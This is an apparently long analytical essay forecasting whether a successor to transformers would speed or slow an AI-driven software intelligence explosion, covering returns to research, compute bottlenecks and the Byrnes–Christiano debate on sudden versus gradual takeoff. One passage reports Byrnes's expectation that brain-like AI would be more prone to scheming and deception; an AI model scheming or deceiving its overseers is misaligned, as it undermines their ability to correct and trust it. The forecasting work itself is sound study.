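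A few experiments would make it much clearer whether the challengers trail for lack of research effort. For example, a laboratory could train a purely recurrent model and a current transformer with 10²³ FLOP each, after publishing its predictions and giving an outside group the same number of tuning attempts. That is enough compute to train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. This is far below the scale of the leading models, so money probably isn't the main obstacle for a large company.

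### Results that laboratories don't publish

Some company may already have run this experiment. It would have little reason to announce the result if the recurrent model lost, and a strong reason to keep it secret if the model had a steeper curve. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone has tried.

Published papers are also a biased sample. If 20 groups test a design that is no better than a transformer, one or two may get a good result by luck, and those groups are the most likely to publish. This makes challengers look better than they are. Secrecy about successful designs could make them look worse, especially if leading closed models already contain recurrent layers.

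MiniMax has been unusually open about its failures, though partly by accident. The public release of M2 still contained code for a sliding-window hybrid that the finished model didn't use. When people asked why, MiniMax explained that the experiment had failed.

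## How a change of approach alters the arithmetic of takeoff

Once AI systems do all the research on AI, better software means more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns parameter r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. A successor to transformers could change r, but it could also change a takeoff in other ways, some of which would have a larger effect at first.

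### Why progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduces the idea with a toy model. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers. One AI researcher finishes these in two months, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finishes in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

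In general, by the earlier formula A = k × E^r, cumulative research E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency A, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. With compute fixed, the workforce has meanwhile doubled. The time for each doubling is therefore

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The exponent is negative only if r is greater than 1, so only then does each doubling take less time than the last. At r = 0.7 each takes 35% longer, and at r = 1.2 each takes 11% less time. (In the toy model, tripling the papers corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and needing 1.5 times as many corresponds to 1.71.)

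The table gives the total time for a series of doublings if the first takes one unit of time. In the last column, a new approach raises r from 0.7 to 1.2 after the fifth doubling, and the sixth doubling takes as long as it would have without the new approach.

| Doublings of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 | r changes from 0.7 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 14.3 |
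| 10 | 53.5 | 6.3 | 27.6 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 8.3 | 43.2 |

The change roughly halves the time for ten doublings. If r stayed at 1.2 indefinitely, the formula would allow unlimited doublings by about 50 units, before the path with r = 0.7 had finished its tenth. Real software would reach some limit first.

This version of the formula exaggerates the effect of r because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for this by multiplying the exponent by a number p, with a median of 0.3. Ten doublings then take 15.4 units at r = 0.7, 8.6 at r = 1.2, and 13.3 if r rises from 0.7 to 1.2 halfway through. The new approach therefore saves 14% of the time, compared with nearly half under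 the formula without p.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate starts from a measurement in image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research. Forethought doubles this to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and raises it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 3 because the compute available for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer move to larger hardware, and to 1.2 because easy improvements will have run out by the time AI takes over the research. Several of these steps are guesses, and a different guess at any one of them could move r across the threshold.

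The simulation holds compute fixed and begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. From then on, r determines whether the pace rises or falls, until the software approaches a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above its starting efficiency.

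Forethought gives about a 60% chance that this process would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one, and about a 40% chance that it would fit three years into four months. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from chips and software together.

Forethought also concludes that progress over a year won't be 30 times as fast as today "absent a major paradigm shift". Without one, 30 years of progress in a single year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of extra efficiency, nearly twice the highest ceiling in the simulation. The simulation leaves out both paradigm shifts and the possibility that the present approach stops improving soon after AI takes over the research. Forethought acknowledges that its results understate the chances of very fast and very slow outcomes as a result.

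### Newer estimates

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of published papers and found central values of r above 1 in image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. These values do not account for fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research input at a company like OpenAI. If only the other third can grow, r falls to a third of its measured value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

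Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what the higher figures would mean. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Full automation hasn't happened yet, but it is getting closer. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

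*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the most recent estimate, separates two things that a single r combines. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Each has its own returns, and both must exceed 1 for a lasting acceleration. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

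Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45 and those for efficiency at 1.07. The efficiency figure is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) divided by the growth rate of research staff (0.86). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

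| Estimate | Central r | Range | Allows for fixed experimental compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | – | 0.5–2 | Yes |
| Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | No; about 0.63 if it did |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | No; about 0.42 if it did |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | No |

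These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1. Over a short period, that matters less than it seems, since ten doublings take 11.8 units at r = 0.95 and 8.7 at r = 1.05. The difference becomes large only if the process continues for a long time.

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* (2026) suggests watching for doubling times to shorten inside the major laboratories. But those laboratories are also adding compute for experiments, so a shorter doubling time wouldn't show whether the extra labour or the extra compute caused it.

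A switch to a new approach could affect a takeoff by causing a jump in efficiency, changing r, raising the ceiling, or changing how much compute research needs.

### A one-time jump in efficiency

If a successor makes software eight times as efficient, it provides three doublings at once. Suppose this happens after the fifth doubling in the example above and r stays at 0.7. If later improvements are as hard to find as they would have been for a transformer at the same level, the jump removes the time that the sixth, seventh and eighth doublings would have taken, and reaching the tenth takes 35.1 units instead of 53.5.

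A young approach might instead come with its own easy improvements. If the next doubling took only as much research as the sixth would have, eight times as many AI researchers would be available to do it, and the total would fall to 11.2 units, compared with 27.6 units with the change in r. The higher r would move ahead only at the nineteenth doubling, so a jump could matter more than a permanent improvement in returns for a takeoff of limited length.

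An eightfold gain in training efficiency may not provide eight times as many AI researchers, though. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models two to four times cheaper to run. Conversely, a recurrent model that needed far less memory for long texts would let the same chips run more AI researchers, even if its loss was no lower than a transformer's.

Switching at the crossover produces no jump, because the two approaches are equally efficient at that point. A laboratory sees a jump only if it switches some time after the crossover, or if the successor has a large advantage that nobody had noticed.

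### A change in r

Returns vary widely between fields. Forethought lists central estimates of r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A very different kind of AI could plausibly fall anywhere in this range, so a successor might have a lower r than transformers.

Forethought also looked at the history of algorithms outside AI, partly as a guide to what might follow a paradigm shift. On large problems, nearly half the families of algorithms had hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. A successor to transformers could belong to the first group, in which case laboratories would get an initial jump and then slower progress.

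A steeper scaling curve is different from a higher r, and it has no direct effect in these models because their training compute doesn't grow. It may still have an indirect effect. If better data or training methods act like extra compute, each improvement would add more ability in an approach with a steeper curve. Forethought notes that its simulation could be too conservative if someone finds an architecture that scales better than past ones.

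### A higher ceiling

In Forethought's simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. That happens after about 1.8 orders of magnitude if the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, and after only about 2.7 if it is 16 away. A higher ceiling matters more if r starts high. At 2.4, progress accelerates for 58% of the way, so raising the ceiling from 11 to 16 extends the acceleration by almost three orders of magnitude.

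Forethought's ceiling, however, is meant to apply to all possible software, not just transformers. It comes from comparing the first fully automated AI researcher, which might take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, with a human, whose lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴. Forethought then adds between 4 and 10 orders of magnitude to that gap for data and learning methods better than the brain's.

A successor can't raise a limit defined in this way. But transformers may have a lower limit of their own, and if they do, the simulation is too optimistic unless something replaces them. So a forecaster who relies on this estimate may already be assuming that a successor will arrive.

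### A change in how much compute research needs

With compute at two thirds of research input, Ho and Whitfill's adjustment lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and progress slows down. If a new approach depended on experiments half as much, so that compute's share was one third, the estimate would fall only to 1.26, and progress would accelerate. This could happen even if the new approach didn't produce better models, as long as researchers could improve it with more thinking and fewer large training runs.

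The adjustment assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute to some degree. Another common formula sets a limit on this. With labour L and compute C both equal to 1 at the start and equally important, the pace of research is

(0.5 × L^−0.2 + 0.5 × C^−0.2)^−5

As L becomes very large, the first term disappears and the pace approaches 0.5^−5, or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure under this formula, where even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. But if a new approach reduced compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, the limit would be about 410.

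The available data can't settle which formula is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that labour could readily replace compute in its basic model, but hardly at all when the model allowed for the need to run experiments at the scale of the leading models. Which result is right seems to depend on how well small experiments predict large ones.

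Forethought suggests that AI researchers short of compute might switch to an approach that needs fewer experiments, perhaps one that designs systems explicitly instead of training them. Such a system would resemble the symbolic AI of earlier decades. Nobody has shown that this would work for general-purpose AI, though some neurosymbolic systems can already test a candidate program in a fraction of a second. A successor to transformers could instead increase the compute needed for research, if its advantages showed up only in very large experiments.

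### Whether past estimates already include such shifts

Some forecasters would leave r unchanged for a possible successor, arguing that the historical record already includes earlier changes of approach. Forethought's definition of software covers new paradigms as well as small refinements, and records that go back to 2012 include the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If similar shifts keep arriving at the same rate per doubling of research, the measured r already averages over periods with and without them, so raising it would count them twice. This holds even though a takeoff might last only a year or two, because AI researchers would fit many doublings of research into that time.

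The opposing argument is that most of the past efficiency gains came from one rare event. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023, measured in doublings, to the switch to transformers. An average based on one such event is a poor basis for estimating how often others will occur.

Suppose research input doubled eight times while efficiency doubled twelve times, and one change of approach supplied eight of those twelve doublings. The measured r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research input, is 1.5, but without the change it would have been 0.5. Now suppose changes of this size arrive at random, on average once every eight doublings of research input. Over the next eight doublings, there is a 37% chance of no change and an r of 0.5, a 37% chance of one change and an r of 1.5, and a 26% chance of two or more changes and an r of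 at least 2.5.

The average is still 1.5, so the first group is right that a forecaster shouldn't raise it. But a takeoff happens only once, and in more than a third of cases r would be well below 1. The possibility of a successor is therefore a better reason to widen the range for r than to raise its middle.

The averaging argument also works better for some estimates than for others. Tadepalli's preferred measure of efficiency is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that dates from 2023. No new approach replaced the transformer in the period this measure covers, so it mostly reflects returns within the current approach, and a successor could add to a forecast based on it. Tadepalli combines the measure with three estimates based on training, some of which go back further.

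### Gains that appear only at large scale

Suppose a challenger's compute-equivalent gain over the transformer is 0.95 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.45 at 10²⁶, as in the earlier example with an exponent of 0.055. As training runs grow 100-fold, the gain rises by about half, even if nobody discovers anything new. Someone who estimated r from this period would mistakenly credit the increase to research. If training runs then stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain would remain 1.45, however many AI researchers were at work.

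Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* applies this reasoning to the historical record. If most of the measured gains came from two innovations that became more valuable as training runs grew, past estimates of r are too high for a takeoff with fixed compute. Epoch AI argues that existing takeoff models ignore this source of progress. That is a little too strong, since one of Forethought's reductions, from 3 to 1.7, roughly allows for it. Forethought based that reduction on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every nine months in one and every 16 months in the other, which held performance fixed.

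The problem may also be less serious than it seems. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency now improves about tenfold a year. Many estimates of r assume threefold, and correcting this would raise r considerably. AI has also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to better data. If better data can keep driving progress, fixed compute may matter less. On balance, Epoch AI considers a takeoff driven by software alone less likely than it did before, but still possible.

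AI researchers might also find improvements whose benefits depend on scale without large training runs, by extrapolating from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But GPT-4 was a familiar design, and it is harder to tell that an unfamiliar one will pull ahead when it still trails at every size the researchers can test. Even if they identified such a design, they would need more chips to benefit from it.

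Compute will probably keep growing during a takeoff, and AI may help produce it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% if AI improves only software, 75% if it also designs better chips, and 90% if robots build the chip factories too. A successor that works best in very large training runs would contribute more in the last two cases, which involve new chips, but those cases would start more slowly because manufacturers need many months to produce a new generation of chips and years to build a factory.

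## Whether a successor would arrive gradually or suddenly

In the worked example of a takeoff, the new approach replaced the old one in a single step, but a real change might take a few weeks or many years. Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that if the change comes suddenly, safety researchers will have to prepare their methods without being able to test them on the new kind of system.

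### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons far better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects a different kind of AI, with a learning method similar to the brain's, to reach it.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning method repeated across 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain also has to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple method can produce general intelligence, and that nobody has discovered how it works.

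Byrnes guesses that such a method could reach human level on a single gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. The discovery might be 5 to 25 years away. But once the method did anything that looked like a step towards general intelligence, he thinks getting from that point to superintelligence would take at most two years and only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

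He expects such a small gap because of how the method would learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but naturally limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. For most of its development, language models would be better at everything it could do, so few people would pay for it or notice it. By the time it could do something new, researchers would already have solved the hard problems.

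### Christiano's case for a gradual one

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual arrival in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a forum post about the essay, he reduces the case to two claims: a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of general AI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. So the worse version would come first, attract customers and investment, and improve from there.

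Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

Christiano thinks the best counterargument is that humans are enormously more capable than chimpanzees, although evolution had little time to separate them. If the first general AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the next version might come as a shock. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers would make even a weak AI as useful as they could. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also gives a low base rate for large technological jumps. Byrnes accepts that they are rare, but points to inventions that could have come years earlier,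 such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin.

Ryan Greenblatt, who built the 2024 program-writing system for ARC puzzles, argued in a comment on *Foom and Doom 1* that brain-like AI would arrive gradually. He expects the first versions to be inefficient and to run in existing data centres, perhaps combined with language models. He also expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He estimates that the takeoff would last six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

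### The case for a slow restart

A successor could also slow progress at first. Developers have spent years building specialised software, selecting training text and devising safety methods for transformers, and a very different system might need new versions of all three.

Byrnes agrees about the safety work, since he expects brain-like AI to be much more prone to scheming and deception, but he doesn't expect developers to wait for it. He thinks deliberate caution would realistically gain months rather than years.

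In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers the argument for delay. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, which laboratories have now done. If someone invents a new approach in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could soon train it at full size.

Alexander also uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law to estimate how soon a successor might appear. If something has lasted T years, the rule gives it a t/(T + t) chance of ending within another t years. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. This is a rough guess that uses no information about the challengers.

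He expects laboratories to stay with language models until scaling stops working, then spend a few months trying the ideas they have shelved. But Moonshot and Alibaba adopted recurrent layers while scaling was still working.

| Point of dispute | Byrnes | Christiano and Greenblatt | Slow restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing resources | Needs very little | Large clusters, human data, perhaps language models | Existing chips, but new software, data and safety methods |
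| Time unnoticed | Until two years or less before superintelligence | Short, because weak versions are useful | Short, but the success is slow to exploit |
| Work after the first clear success | 0–30 person-years | Many improvements over months or years | Years of rebuilding |

### What a successor could reuse

Hybrids can reuse almost everything, including a finished transformer. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, converted two of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models with a method called FlashMorph:

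1. They gave each attention layer a linear-attention partner and trained the partner to produce the same output.
2. They let each layer mix the two outputs, with a share α from full attention and 1 − α from its partner. Training adjusted all the shares together to match the original model while keeping their total low. The layers with the highest shares kept full attention.
3. They trained the resulting hybrid to give the same next-token probabilities as the original transformer.
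4. They trained it further on long texts.

The second stage chooses which attention layers to keep without testing every possible arrangement. A 28-layer network that keeps seven has about 1.2 million of them. Lan and colleagues used long documents with random passkeys hidden in them, so that layers needed for retrieval would get a high share. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, choosing the layers took 2.1 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,560 for PostNAS, the search method behind Jet-Nemotron. Neither figure includes the other stages of conversion.

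The larger hybrid, with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers, scored 63.4% on common-sense tests and 70.2% on recall tests, slightly above the original's 62.0% and 67.9%. The smaller one, with 0.6 billion parameters, dropped from 68.9% to 62.1% on recall. A converted model processed a 256,000-token prompt 2.8 times as fast as the original. The extra training may explain the small accuracy gains. None of these tests measures multi-hop reasoning, which MiniMax's first hybrid was weak at.

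A developer therefore has to redo very little to adopt this kind of challenger, and can replace attention with recurrence a few layers at a time. That fits Christiano's view well. But a hybrid trained to copy a transformer's answers is unlikely to become much more capable than the transformer. Conversion mainly reduces the computation needed to use existing abilities on long texts.

Developers can also convert transformers into diffusion models, as they did with Dream. World models such as V-JEPA 2 can use the same chips but need video and records of robot movements, which are harder to collect than text. The restart argument is therefore probably strongest for world models.

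A brain-like method might have little use for trained models or human text. Greenblatt suggests that developers could still add a large amount of imitation, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human data, to get useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks this would interfere with learning, because a person who hears a puzzling statement learns more by asking what it means than by automatically repeating it. Nobody can test this disagreement until the method exists.

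### How long it could stay unnoticed

Two of today's challengers support Christiano's claim that weak versions of a new approach attract money. LeCun's company raised over a billion dollars with about a dozen employees, and Inception has paying customers although its models are far from the best.

Byrnes could reply that investors are backing the wrong methods and that the right one wouldn't need their money. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, so training it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousandth of that is 3% of the compute used in the largest xLSTM run. If Byrnes is right about the compute, many university groups could train such a system without a large cluster.

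The transformer wasn't hidden in this way, because it already beat the LSTM in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues tested. A successor could stay unnoticed longer if it lost every small comparison and won only in large training runs. But it would then need a large laboratory's money to win, which is almost the opposite of Byrnes's scenario.

Secrecy could also make a gradual change look sudden. If a company spent two years steadily improving a new design in private, competitors and governments would see all the progress at once on the day of release.

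### How much work follows the first success

Byrnes returned to this question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), noting that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now does it for $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests this could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. On these figures, seven years of work on methods and engineering together gave a factor of only 12.5.

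Byrnes infers from an analogy, which he calls weak evidence, that people get close to the limits of a method fairly quickly, apart from gains through data and hardware. A brain-like method wouldn't depend on large datasets, and its small training runs would let researchers test changes faster. It might therefore not be delayed by a long series of improvements.

He also guesses that an early, careless implementation might be 20 times less efficient than a polished one. It would then need 20 gaming chips instead of one, which would hardly delay anyone. Greenblatt thinks the first useful systems might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and that closing this gap would take a while even if the core idea were simple.

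Greenblatt uses AlphaZero to make the same point. He estimates that a tenfold increase in compute raised its skill by two to four standard deviations, measured among human Go players. Going from a skilled player to one far beyond the best human, about 5.5 standard deviations, would therefore take 30 to 300 times as much compute. In practice, he expects AI near the top of the human range to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

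Another commenter argued that evolution builds complex organs through small changes that each help, so a partial copy of the brain's method should be partly useful. Someone replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine from cruder ones that worked, but someone copying it part by part might have an engine that doesn't move until the last part is in place.

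The present challengers have needed several more steps after their first successes. Mercury has grown greatly since its first version but still competes with small models. MiniMax's hybrid looked ready but failed at a larger scale. Kimi Delta Attention moved faster, going from a research paper in late 2025 to use in the model ranked third in the world in July 2026. But it replaced only one component of a mature system, and researchers had been working on linear attention for years.

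### When AI does the research

AI can already do much of the work that a new design needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed 50% of the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Writing fast software for a new recurrent layer is that kind of task, so the lack of tools that held back hybrids in 2025 should matter less and less.

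Inception, one of the challengers, reported that agents running Mercury 3 made the model 16% faster. Five improvements of that size would roughly double its speed. But making an existing design faster falls far short of inventing a better one, and such engineering gains eventually run out.

AI researchers could also test many neglected ideas. The compute for one run of 10²³ FLOP would be enough for 10,000 runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1,000 ideas tested ten times each. Some would look good by chance. If the measured loss of each idea varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 1,000 useless ideas would appear to lower the loss by about 0.032. Repeating the tests of the 50 best-scoring ideas with fresh random settings would take 5% more compute and catch most of these false successes.

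Small tests would still miss ideas that help only at large scale. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as many chip-hours to train as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, but its most effective innovations work best at scale. Thousands of small tests might have ranked those innovations too low.

Automated search already takes little compute when people have defined the options. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved FlashMorph by testing actual hybrids instead of mixtures and letting their weights adapt during the search. Choosing the layers took at most 3.57 GPU-hours for models of up to 8 billion parameters. But the search can only arrange known kinds of layer, and inventing a new kind is a much more open problem.

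Byrnes expected language models to help with that problem only as tools, like programming libraries. Language models have since found the Navier–Stokes proof and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which makes his comparison harder to defend. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis infers more generally that if language models can do original mathematics and machine-learning research, they might invent an approach beyond deep learning, even if their judgement is poor in other fields.

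AI systems that do research might also refine transformers faster than any rival can catch up. Suppose a challenger is a quarter as efficient as the transformer, but improves fourfold a year while the transformer improves threefold. It catches up in 4.8 years. If AI doubles the pace of research on both, they improve 16-fold and ninefold a year, and the challenger catches up in 2.4 years. If AI doubles the pace only for transformers, they improve ninefold a year while the challenger still improves fourfold, so the gap widens. This last case is quite plausible, because laboratories have a strong reason to use AI research systems to improve the models they already sell.

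Automation also makes the number of steps a poorer guide to how long they take. With Forethought's 30 fast copies per researcher, a company that now has 100 researchers would have the labour of 90,000. If the work divided perfectly and experiments caused no delay, 30 person-years of research would take about three hours, 3,000 would take 12 days and a million would take 11 years. Experiments would cause delays, but a successor could pass through many weaker versions, as Christiano expects, and still do so within a few months.

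### Signs to watch for before a crossover

Byrnes's view would gain support if a small group trained a system from scratch on a few chips and it learned difficult new skills from about as much experience as a person needs. The evidence would be more convincing if the system did something language models couldn't, and if adding its parts to a transformer helped little. Tiny recursive models looked a little like this on the ARC puzzles, until an ordinary transformer using similar compute matched them.

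The best sign for Christiano's view would be a challenger whose compute-equivalent gain rose over several generations, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8, while customers paid for each version. Leading models would probably adopt more and more of the new design along the way, as hybrids such as Kimi K3.1 Pro already do.

A slow restart would show up as a long delay between a design's first clear win in matched training runs and its use in a leading product. For Kimi Delta Attention, that delay was less than a year. The restart argument would look much stronger if a world model beat language models at controlling robots in a fair test, and companies then spent several years collecting data and repeating safety work before they could sell it.
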